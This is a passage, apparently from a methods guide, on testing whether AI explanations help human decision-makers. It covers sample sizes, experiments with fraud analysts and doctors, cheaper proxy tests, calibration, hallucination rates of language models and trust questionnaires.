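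Many studies have about 25 people per group. The 500 decisions made by each group carry only as much information as about 256 independent ones, so such a study has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a real improvement of 5 points. It can reliably detect only improvements of about 9 points or more. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is useless. The size of a significant result is also suspect, because a difference must reach about 6.6 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant estimate in the explanation's favour will be too high.

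Giving each person more cases helps only up to a point. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.05, those decisions can never provide more information than 20 independent ones, however many the person makes, so each group needs at least 45 people.

The study needs fewer people if everyone works both with and without the explanation, because differences in general skill then cancel out. If the explanation helps everyone about equally, 43 people who each decide 20 cases with it and 20 without it would be enough. The two sets of cases must be different, and half the people should start with the explanation so that practice does not favour either condition. If everybody sees the same 20 cases, a single case on which the explanation happens to help can move the result by up to 5 percentage points.

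### The fraud-analyst experiments

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much experimental design can affect the result. An online retailer used a model to score every purchase for fraud risk. The system automatically approved low-risk purchases and declined high-risk ones, and the analysts reviewed most of the rest.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 200 purchases with only the purchase data and 200 with the model's score as well. They also tested three feature attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, giving the analysts 300 purchases per method with the score and an explanation. Half the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the data alone, 51 per cent with the score, and 57 to 60 per cent with the score and an explanation. They were faster with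 the score, taking 45 seconds per purchase instead of 60. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations recovered part of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score.

The evidence for this was weak. The researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of 15 points, and the gain of 6 to 9 points from explanations was not statistically significant. Even the fall from 62 to 51 per cent was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level they used.

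In their follow-up, Amarasinghe and colleagues made the test more like the analysts' job. They used the real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15 per cent, and let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also raised the sample to 500 purchases per condition and added two kinds of uninformative explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

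They also measured the outcome in money, as the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost:

revenue lost = (3 × value of fraud approved + 0.8 × value of honest purchases blocked) ÷ (4 × value of all honest purchases)

An honest purchase counts as four times its price because the customer will probably come back and spend another three times that amount. Missed fraud costs three times the price, since it brings fees and attracts more fraud. Blocking an honest purchase costs only 0.8 times the price, because many customers will pay another way or return later.

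| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

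This time the score made the analysts more accurate as well as faster. The times include ten minutes for every purchase sent to a senior colleague, and a drop in these referrals accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and they slowed the analysts down. The analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations.

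The table also shows why accuracy was the wrong measure. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue, because they blocked fewer honest purchases and missed more fraud. Neither difference from the score alone was significant. An analyst who approved everything would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than in any of the seven conditions, but would have caught no fraud.

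Amarasinghe and colleagues present their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one, and describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant, at least compared with the score alone. So neither experiment established that explanations made the analysts more accurate than the score alone did. The effect of the score did reverse, but the follow-up changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the reversal.

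The follow-up also has weaknesses. The retailer had only three analysts, and even 500 purchases per condition are enough to reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. The researchers settled the cost weights after the experiment. They also ran the conditions in a fixed order, with the data first, then the score, then SHAP, and the uninformative explanations last. By then, the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. But practice is unlikely to explain the slowdown, since it should have made the analysts faster in the later conditions. In interviews, the analysts asked for a way to check the explanations against past decisions and see how accurate they had been before, which the explanations did not offer.

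### Recent experiments with doctors

The best recent experiment has far more participants and assigned them to groups at random. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without advice. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4, now an old language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each group had 23 to 30 people.

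Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list of five made no significant difference compared with working alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large. The sample-size calculation predicts an interval about this wide for groups of this size.

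The comparison is also not quite fair, because the groups received different diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. One extra correct case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every version, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They object that this analysis leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice. A cleaner design would generate one diagnosis and one explanation for each case and hide the explanation from one group.

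Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30 per cent of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or only the diagnosis. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so they would have scored higher on the study's cases by always agreeing with it.

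Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists judge 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles with a model's diagnosis, and later judge them again with an explanation that named and marked the telltale features. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of image, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. The gain is statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists got worse while 34 improved. Everyone also saw the explanations second, on images they had already judged. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember such images poorly, but practice with the task could also have improved their accuracy, so half the dermatologists should have started with the explanations.

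The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. Kraft and colleagues had eight professionals mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings under three conditions: without help, with a model's suggestions, and with suggestions plus explanations. When the professionals used the model to check their finished work, those with explanations identified awakenings about 30 per cent better than those without. This checking took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. The size of the gain is very uncertain because only eight people took part.

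### Common faults

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight (15.7 per cent) of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. Several faults recur and are easy to check for in a study plan or a published paper.

- The model is wrong too often. Suppose an explanation leads users to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong outputs, but also 2 more of every 100 right ones. If the model in the test is wrong 30 per cent of the time, users gain 6 points of accuracy and lose 1.4. If the real model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they gain 1 point and lose 1.9, so an explanation that passed the test would do harm in use.
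- The mix of cases is unrealistic. Half the images in the skin cancer study were melanomas, whereas most of the moles that dermatologists see are harmless. People who expect more cancer or fraud than usual may judge differently.
- There is no model-only baseline, so readers can't tell whether users would have done better by accepting every output.
- Users can solve the task unaided. If they are already right 97 per cent of the time, even a perfect explanation can add only 3 points. A short pilot without the model would reveal this.
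- The answer key favours the model. In the sleep study, the model and the people it assisted beat unaided experts when the researchers scored them against the same clinical standard that had trained the model. Agreeing with the model then counts partly as being right. Kraft and colleagues also built a second answer key from the combined judgements of several experts.
- There are too few participants. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight kidney specialists were 10 points more accurate with an AI system than without it, a difference that would look impressive in a headline. The p-value was 0.619, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about 62 per cent of the time even if the system made no difference.

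## Cheaper tests and when they mislead

By the calculation above, the bank would need 88 loan officers in each group to test its explanation properly, and many banks don't have that many to spare. Designers often settle for a cheaper substitute, such as a simplified task, a satisfaction survey, a computed score or a simulated user. None of these measures whether officers make better decisions, so an explanation can do well on any of them without helping officers.

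### Predicting what the model will do

A standard simplified task is to predict the model's behavior, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and says what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different one.

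The bank's model has a limit of 10 per cent. A new applicant owes 14,000 dollars, started work six months ago and is otherwise typical. In forward simulation, the right answer is a refusal, because the estimate is 13 per cent: the typical 7, plus 2 points for debt above 12,000 dollars and 4 for the short time in the job. In counterfactual simulation, one right answer is "another six months in the job", which lowers the estimate to 9 per cent.

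Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use a variant that is easier to score. They change the input themselves and ask people to predict what the model will do. If this applicant owed only 12,000 dollars, the estimate would be 11 per cent and the bank would still refuse. Someone who had learned only that debt counts against applicants might well get this wrong.

Such tests are cheap because members of the public can take them and the right answer is the model's output, which the researcher already has. But they are easy to run badly. A LIME explanation, for example, includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees it next to the test case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They also measured how well people did before seeing explanations, and balanced the cases the model got right and wrong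 so that nobody could score well just by working out the true answer rather than the model's.

With these precautions, few explanations helped. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics tried five kinds of explanation on film reviews and census records. LIME raised their accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from about 71 per cent. Explanations that compared a case with a typical past case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points, from 63 per cent. These were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one, so either could be due to chance.

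Even when explanations really help people predict a model's answers, they may not lead to better decisions. The classic evidence comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which tested the same two kinds of explanation on a prediction task and a decision task. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right three times in four. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with each kind of explanation in turn.

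| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted it correctly when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Nothing in the prediction task's results suggested the 15-point difference in the last row. People's preferences also reversed between the tasks. In the prediction task 62 per cent preferred the similar meals, but in the decision task 63 per cent preferred the lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when using them.

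Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the answer when making a decision. The two tasks also differed in other ways; for instance, people in the prediction task knew the true fat content. Each of the 65 people saw only three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

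They also found a problem with asking people to think aloud, a common and inexpensive way to test software. When 11 people did the decision task aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

Researchers still use simulation tests, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual ones to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes both kinds as a way to check whether users have an accurate mental model of the AI's logic, but recent evidence casts some doubt on that too. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Each graph highlighted the part of the line that supposedly decided its class. Some participants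 predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people with no stake in a task put less effort into it than real users would. Testing with paid volunteers may therefore underestimate how closely users read an explanation, whereas a prediction task may overestimate it, and a designer cannot tell which error is larger.

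### Satisfaction ratings

A few survey questions are easy to add to a test. In the pension experiment, however, people liked placebic (filler) explanations as much as real ones. Each of the three groups had 63 people, so Shymanski and colleagues could also check whether people who gave higher ratings did better in the test. They calculated the correlation between each rating and the size of people's errors. The correlation would be close to −1 if satisfied people made much smaller errors and 0 if ratings and errors were unrelated.

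Satisfaction with the software and its explanations had a correlation of −0.07 with errors, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was −0.32 for how much people thought the explanations had helped them, and −0.39 for how well they thought the practice had prepared them. These two correlations are stronger, but people gave the ratings after the test, in which the software had shown them their errors and the bonus they had earned, so anyone who had seen a good score had an obvious reason to say that the practice worked. Even at face value, a correlation of −0.39 means that ratings account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in errors.

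The same researchers found a similar pattern in chess. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised on up to ten puzzles with a program that recommended moves, then solved up to five without help. One group saw only the recommendations. A second also read filler such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read real explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People scored higher for solving puzzles quickly and in few moves.

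In the test, people who had read real explanations scored 26 per cent higher than those who had read filler. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. But during practice, when the explanations were on the screen, the filler group had the highest average score, so a designer who measured performance only then might have chosen the filler.

The chess evidence is weaker than the pension evidence. The researchers discarded unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts, which left test results from 70 people, 25 of them in each explanation group. About 30 people per group answered the survey, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

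Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual simulation. Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked performance only in the group whose highlighting was completely correct. Designers rarely know that an explanation is completely correct, so this finding rarely justifies relying on ratings. Experts' ratings may be more informative, since experts can recognise an uninformative reason in their own field, but most participants in these experiments were not experts.

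### Computed scores

A computer can score thousands of explanations without any participants. The best-known score is fidelity. Many explanations, including LIME's, rest on a simplified model that imitates the original one, and fidelity is how often the two agree:

fidelity = cases in which both models give the same output ÷ all cases

High fidelity can hide failures in the cases that users care about. Suppose the bank explains its decisions with a simplified model that uses debt, income and late payments but leaves out time with the current employer. The bank compares this model with the one it is meant to explain on 10,000 applications.

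| | Simplified model approves | Simplified model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model approves** | 9,360 | 40 |
| **Original model refuses** | 240 | 360 |

The models agree on 9,720 applications, so fidelity is 97.2 per cent, but a model that approved everyone would score 94 per cent. Applicants mostly want an explanation when the bank refuses them, and the simplified model agrees with only 60 per cent of the 600 refusals. Most of the other 240 applicants recently changed jobs or seem to have done so, like the clinic worker whose employer changed its name. The simplified model would have approved them, so it cannot explain why the bank refused. A loan officer who relied on it would have no reason to check the payslips.

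The bank should therefore calculate fidelity separately for refusals and for any other group of cases in which someone will act on the explanation. Even perfect fidelity shows only that the two models' outputs match. If low earners in the test data all live in two districts, a simplified model that uses addresses can agree every time with an original that uses income, and an auditor would investigate addresses instead of income.

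Some feature attributions don't come with a simplified model to compare with the original. For these, researchers use "fidelity" more loosely to mean how accurately the scores reflect what drove the output. They can estimate it, for example, by removing the inputs with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes. Estimates from different methods can differ for the same explanation.

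It is also unclear how much a better score helps users. Baer and colleagues built the simulated AI, so they could set the accuracy of its highlighting exactly. The highlighted stretch overlapped with the decisive one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. People predicted the AI's answers less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100 per cent, but they did no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Raising a score from 85 to 95 per cent may therefore not help users, although with about 50 people per group the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

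### Simulated users

In a simulation, an algorithm replaces the human participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave an algorithm exactly the information a participant would get. For each kind of explanation, they trained it on cases with the right answers and then tested it on new ones. If the algorithm does well on the new cases, the explanation contains the information the task requires.

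Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used Hase and Bansal's results. The second was to say whether the model's output would rise if one input rose, and the third was to spot whether someone had corrupted the model's training data by filling in missing values with an average. They recruited 20 people per explanation for each of these last two tasks. The table gives the algorithm's accuracy with the most data they tried.

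| Task | Explanation | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether the output would rise | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM (a separate effect for each input) | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Spot corrupted data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
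| | None | 67% | 41% |

On every task, the algorithm identified the explanations that helped people most, but it overestimated people's accuracy by 12 to 36 points. Small differences in its results were also unreliable. On the second task, for example, it did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

The method can also help design a test. The algorithm detected corrupted data 63 per cent of the time with SHAP explanations of a single case, 84 per cent with ten cases, and almost 100 per cent with a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their participants charts that combined many cases.

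A poor result from the algorithm is more informative than a good one. If the algorithm can't do the task after a thousand practice cases, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and people will struggle unless they have knowledge the algorithm lacks. If it succeeds, people may still fail to notice or understand the information it used. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) is consistent with this, since its simulated users performed like the better human participants. Only 7 of the 17 differences between explanations found in simulation also appeared with real users, though none went in the opposite direction.

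Language models can stand in for people without special training, both to do tasks and to answer survey questions. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five published human studies to 14 multimodal models, which can interpret both images and text. They tested whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people had, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

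| Human study | What people did | Average rank correlation | Models with exactly the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from examples | Learned most from counterfactuals, less from causes and least from bare examples | 0.71 | 8 of 14 |
| Judging incomes with an AI's advice | Did best with similar past cases, then with no advice, then with feature scores | 0.67 | 4 of 14 |
| Choosing a film | Rated how likely they were to see a film after each of six explanations | 0.76 | None |
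| Improving a diabetes model | Did best with facts about both data and model, then data only, then model only | 0.57 | 6 of 14 |
| Responding to a loan refusal | Were less willing to make bigger changes | 0.51 | Not applicable |

These averages are less impressive than they look, because when a study compares only three conditions, half of all possible orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the right one. The number of exact matches is more informative, since a random order would match one time in six, or for about two of the 14 models. By that measure, the models did well on learning and on the diabetes task, but not much better than chance on incomes.

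The orders found in the human studies may not be reliable either. In the learning study, people's accuracy was 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent, and Kenny and colleagues note that not every such difference was statistically significant. The models' tasks also differed from the originals. For example, people had learned about blood alcohol, but the models got an invented rule in case they had already learned the real formula.

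This substitute can fail. Two Claude models tended towards the opposite order on the diabetes task. In a second version of the advice study, which asked for people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations could help little, so Kenny and colleagues left it out of the main results. A more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall agreement, at 0.88, while Claude 4.8 Opus reached 0.61.

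More models got the order right when the difference between people's results was large. That limits the savings, because a small test with people can also detect a large difference.

A language model standing in for human participants can rank experimental conditions much as people do and still misestimate how often people rely on an AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models to try to reproduce an experiment in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose to use the answer or look it up themselves. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best model's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between school subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points on average, whereas assuming no difference gave an error of 4.6.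 Another model ranked the experimental conditions almost as people had, but its rates were off by 31 points.

These problems also occur outside research on explanations. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published findings about human behaviour. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Many of the rest differed from the human effect in size by more than a factor of two.

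### When a substitute is enough

A cheaper test is usually good enough to reject an explanation, but not to approve one for decisions in which errors do serious harm. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of explanation. They also accept such scores when a method is still immature or when experiments with people would be unethical. The table gives a rule for each substitute test.

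| Substitute | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | If anticipating the model is the user's real task, as it is for a safety driver in a self-driving car | If the user must decide whether to accept an output |
| Satisfaction ratings | To choose between explanations that have already led to equally good decisions | If nobody has measured the decisions |
| Fidelity | To reject an explanation that scores badly on the cases users will act on | To show that users will understand an explanation or decide better with it |
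| A trained algorithm | To drop an explanation with which it fails, if users have no other relevant knowledge | To predict how accurate people will be |
| Language models as participants | To cut a long list of very different explanations to a few that people can test | If the explanations are similar, or the designer needs to know how often people will rely on the system |

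## Measuring a system's reliability and users' confidence in it

A designer has to measure both how reliable a system is and how reliable its users think it is, under the same conditions and in the same units, because better decisions don't show that users trust the system to the right degree.

A hypothetical security company uses a model to report whether each camera image of a warehouse yard shows a person. Guards read the reports and decide whether to go and look. The company tests the model on 200 images, and 180 of its reports are right.

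### Accuracy and its margin of error

The measured accuracy is 180 ÷ 200 = 90 per cent, but another 200 images would have given a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows which true accuracies are reasonably consistent with the result. The Wilson formula for it works well even when the sample is small or the accuracy is close to 100 per cent:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

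Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96. With 180 right out of 200, the interval runs from about 85 to 93 per cent. If a rival model got 184 out of another 200 right, the company would have no good reason to prefer it. Halving the margin takes about four times as many images. With 1,800 right out of 2,000, the interval would run from 88.6 to 91.2 per cent.

The interval accounts only for chance in which images were selected for the test. It assumes that the images are independent, but 200 frames from the same ten minutes of video would provide far less information than 200 separate scenes. It also does not account for conditions missing from the test, such as snow.

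### Accuracy in different conditions

Of the 200 images, 40 come from the night shift. Splitting the results changes the picture.

| Images | Number | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 160 | 152 | 95% | 90–97% |
| Night | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |

The model is 95 per cent accurate on daytime images and 70 per cent accurate on night images, which gives an overall accuracy of 90 per cent when one image in five is taken at night. In December, when perhaps half the images are taken at night, its overall accuracy would fall to 82.5 per cent. Reports of accuracy therefore need to state the test conditions and the proportion of the data from each.

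The company should separately test conditions that users can recognise, such as darkness or rain, because users can then adjust how much they rely on the system. It should choose these conditions before it sees the results, as with the measures in a usability test. Very small groups of images are of little use, since a system with a true accuracy of 89 per cent could get only 7 out of 10 right. It is better to collect extra images of a few important conditions and then weight the results by how common each condition is in use.

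Accuracy also counts missed people and false alarms together, while recall and precision measure them separately. Recall is the share of images containing a person in which the model detects one, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. A guard deciding whether to skip a patrol needs to know the recall. Precision matters more to a guard who often has to go out and check false alarms caused by foxes.

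### Rare failures

Suppose the model also controls a gate that must not close on anyone, and the gate has no failures in 300 trials. The company can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, because a gate that fails on average once in 100 closings would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

According to the rule of three, after n trials with no failures, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is 1 per cent for 300 trials and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

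The company would need three million trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a million closings. Few organisations can run that many, which is one reason aviation engineers simulate rare collisions. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so three hundred closings on a dry afternoon with a cooperative colleague are little evidence of how the system would respond to a child running after a ball.

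### The model's own probabilities

Many models attach a probability to each output. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the outputs to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out to be right. (Trust calibration, by contrast, concerns the user's confidence.) The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester sorts the outputs into bins by probability, finds the gap between the average probability and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

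expected calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − average probability_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. The 200 yard images might divide up like this.

| Model's probability that its report is right | Images | Average probability | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 140 | 97% | 95% (133 right) | 2 points |
| 80–90% | 40 | 85% | 80% (32 right) | 5 points |
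| Below 80% | 20 | 65% | 75% (15 right) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4 points. The model's probabilities are off by about that much on average.

A low error does not make the probabilities useful. A model that gave every report a probability of 90 per cent would have an error of zero in this test, because it was right 90 per cent of the time, but guards could not use its probabilities to decide which reports to check. It would be overconfident by 20 percentage points at night and underconfident by 5 by day, and these errors cancel out because there are four times as many day images. The company should therefore calculate the error separately for day and night.

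The figure is also unreliable when the test set is small. The 10-point gap in the last bin is based on only 20 images and could easily be due to chance. The formula uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out, and even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a measured error above zero.

A model's probabilities may be accurate on familiar images but inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as an image too blurred for anyone to read. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In their example, a military analyst uses a model that identifies enemy vehicles, and the enemy introduces a new camouflage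 pattern. The model should report high epistemic uncertainty because it was not trained on the pattern. An explanation on its own could mislead the analyst, they argue, since the model's internal representation of such an image may be meaningless. They add that estimating epistemic uncertainty reliably is still a technical challenge.

### How often language models guess

A language model can express uncertainty more simply by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The definition of its main measure appears in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

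hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, and it varies widely among leading models. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates for two newer OpenAI models, 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

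Readers can easily misread a rate of 50 per cent as meaning that half the model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Any two of the three figures determine the third, so readers can work out roughly how many of every 100 questions a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or does neither.

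| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Right, when the answer was either right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% |

The last column is the one that matters to a user deciding whether to believe an answer. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, 46, but warrant quite different levels of confidence. Fable would give more right answers to a user who checks every one, but a user who checks none would be misled about ten times as often as with Gemini.

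Knowing more does not by itself make a model guess less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent respectively. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, down from its predecessor's 92 per cent, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

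With 3,000 questions, the differences in the table are too large to be due to chance. But the questions are difficult by design, and the current version leaves out those that had become too easy, so the models are probably wrong less often in everyday use. A company that wants to know how far its staff should trust a model's answers has to test the model on the questions its staff ask.

### Trust questionnaires

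The security company now knows how reliable its model is and has to find out how reliable the guards think it is. Most researchers would give the guards a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications that measure trust in AI use one.

The most common questionnaire for measuring trust is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Hoffman and colleagues later wrote a shorter one for explainable AI that borrows some of the earlier scale's ideas. The newest questionnaires are short enough to repeat during a task. For example, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cuts the 12 items to three.

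| Questionnaire | Items | Sample items | Items about distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12, rated 1 to 7 | "The system is dependable"; "The system is deceptive"; "I am wary of the system" | 5 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8, rated 1 to 5 | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable"; "I am wary of the tool" | 1 |
| McGrath and colleagues' short form | 3, rated 1 to 7 | "I am confident in the AI assistant"; "The AI assistant is reliable"; "I can trust the AI assistant" | 0 |

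Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because correlations between the two were about −0.95 in their data. On that view, a researcher can reverse the answers to the five distrust items, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then average all 12 items.

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes in a study of 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other. In the failures, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but far from perfect. A statistical model with a single underlying attitude fitted the answers poorly. A model that separated trust from distrust fitted better,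 though it still missed one of the researchers' own standards for a good fit. The researchers strongly advise against a single total and recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

A single overall score can hide differences in what users think. Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, which may be the ideal attitude to that chatbot. If this person answered 6 to all 12 items, their overall score would be 4.3 after reverse-scoring the distrust items. A newcomer with no opinion who answered 4 to every item would score 4.0. The scores are nearly the same, but the newcomer needs basic information about the chatbot and the experienced user may need nothing.

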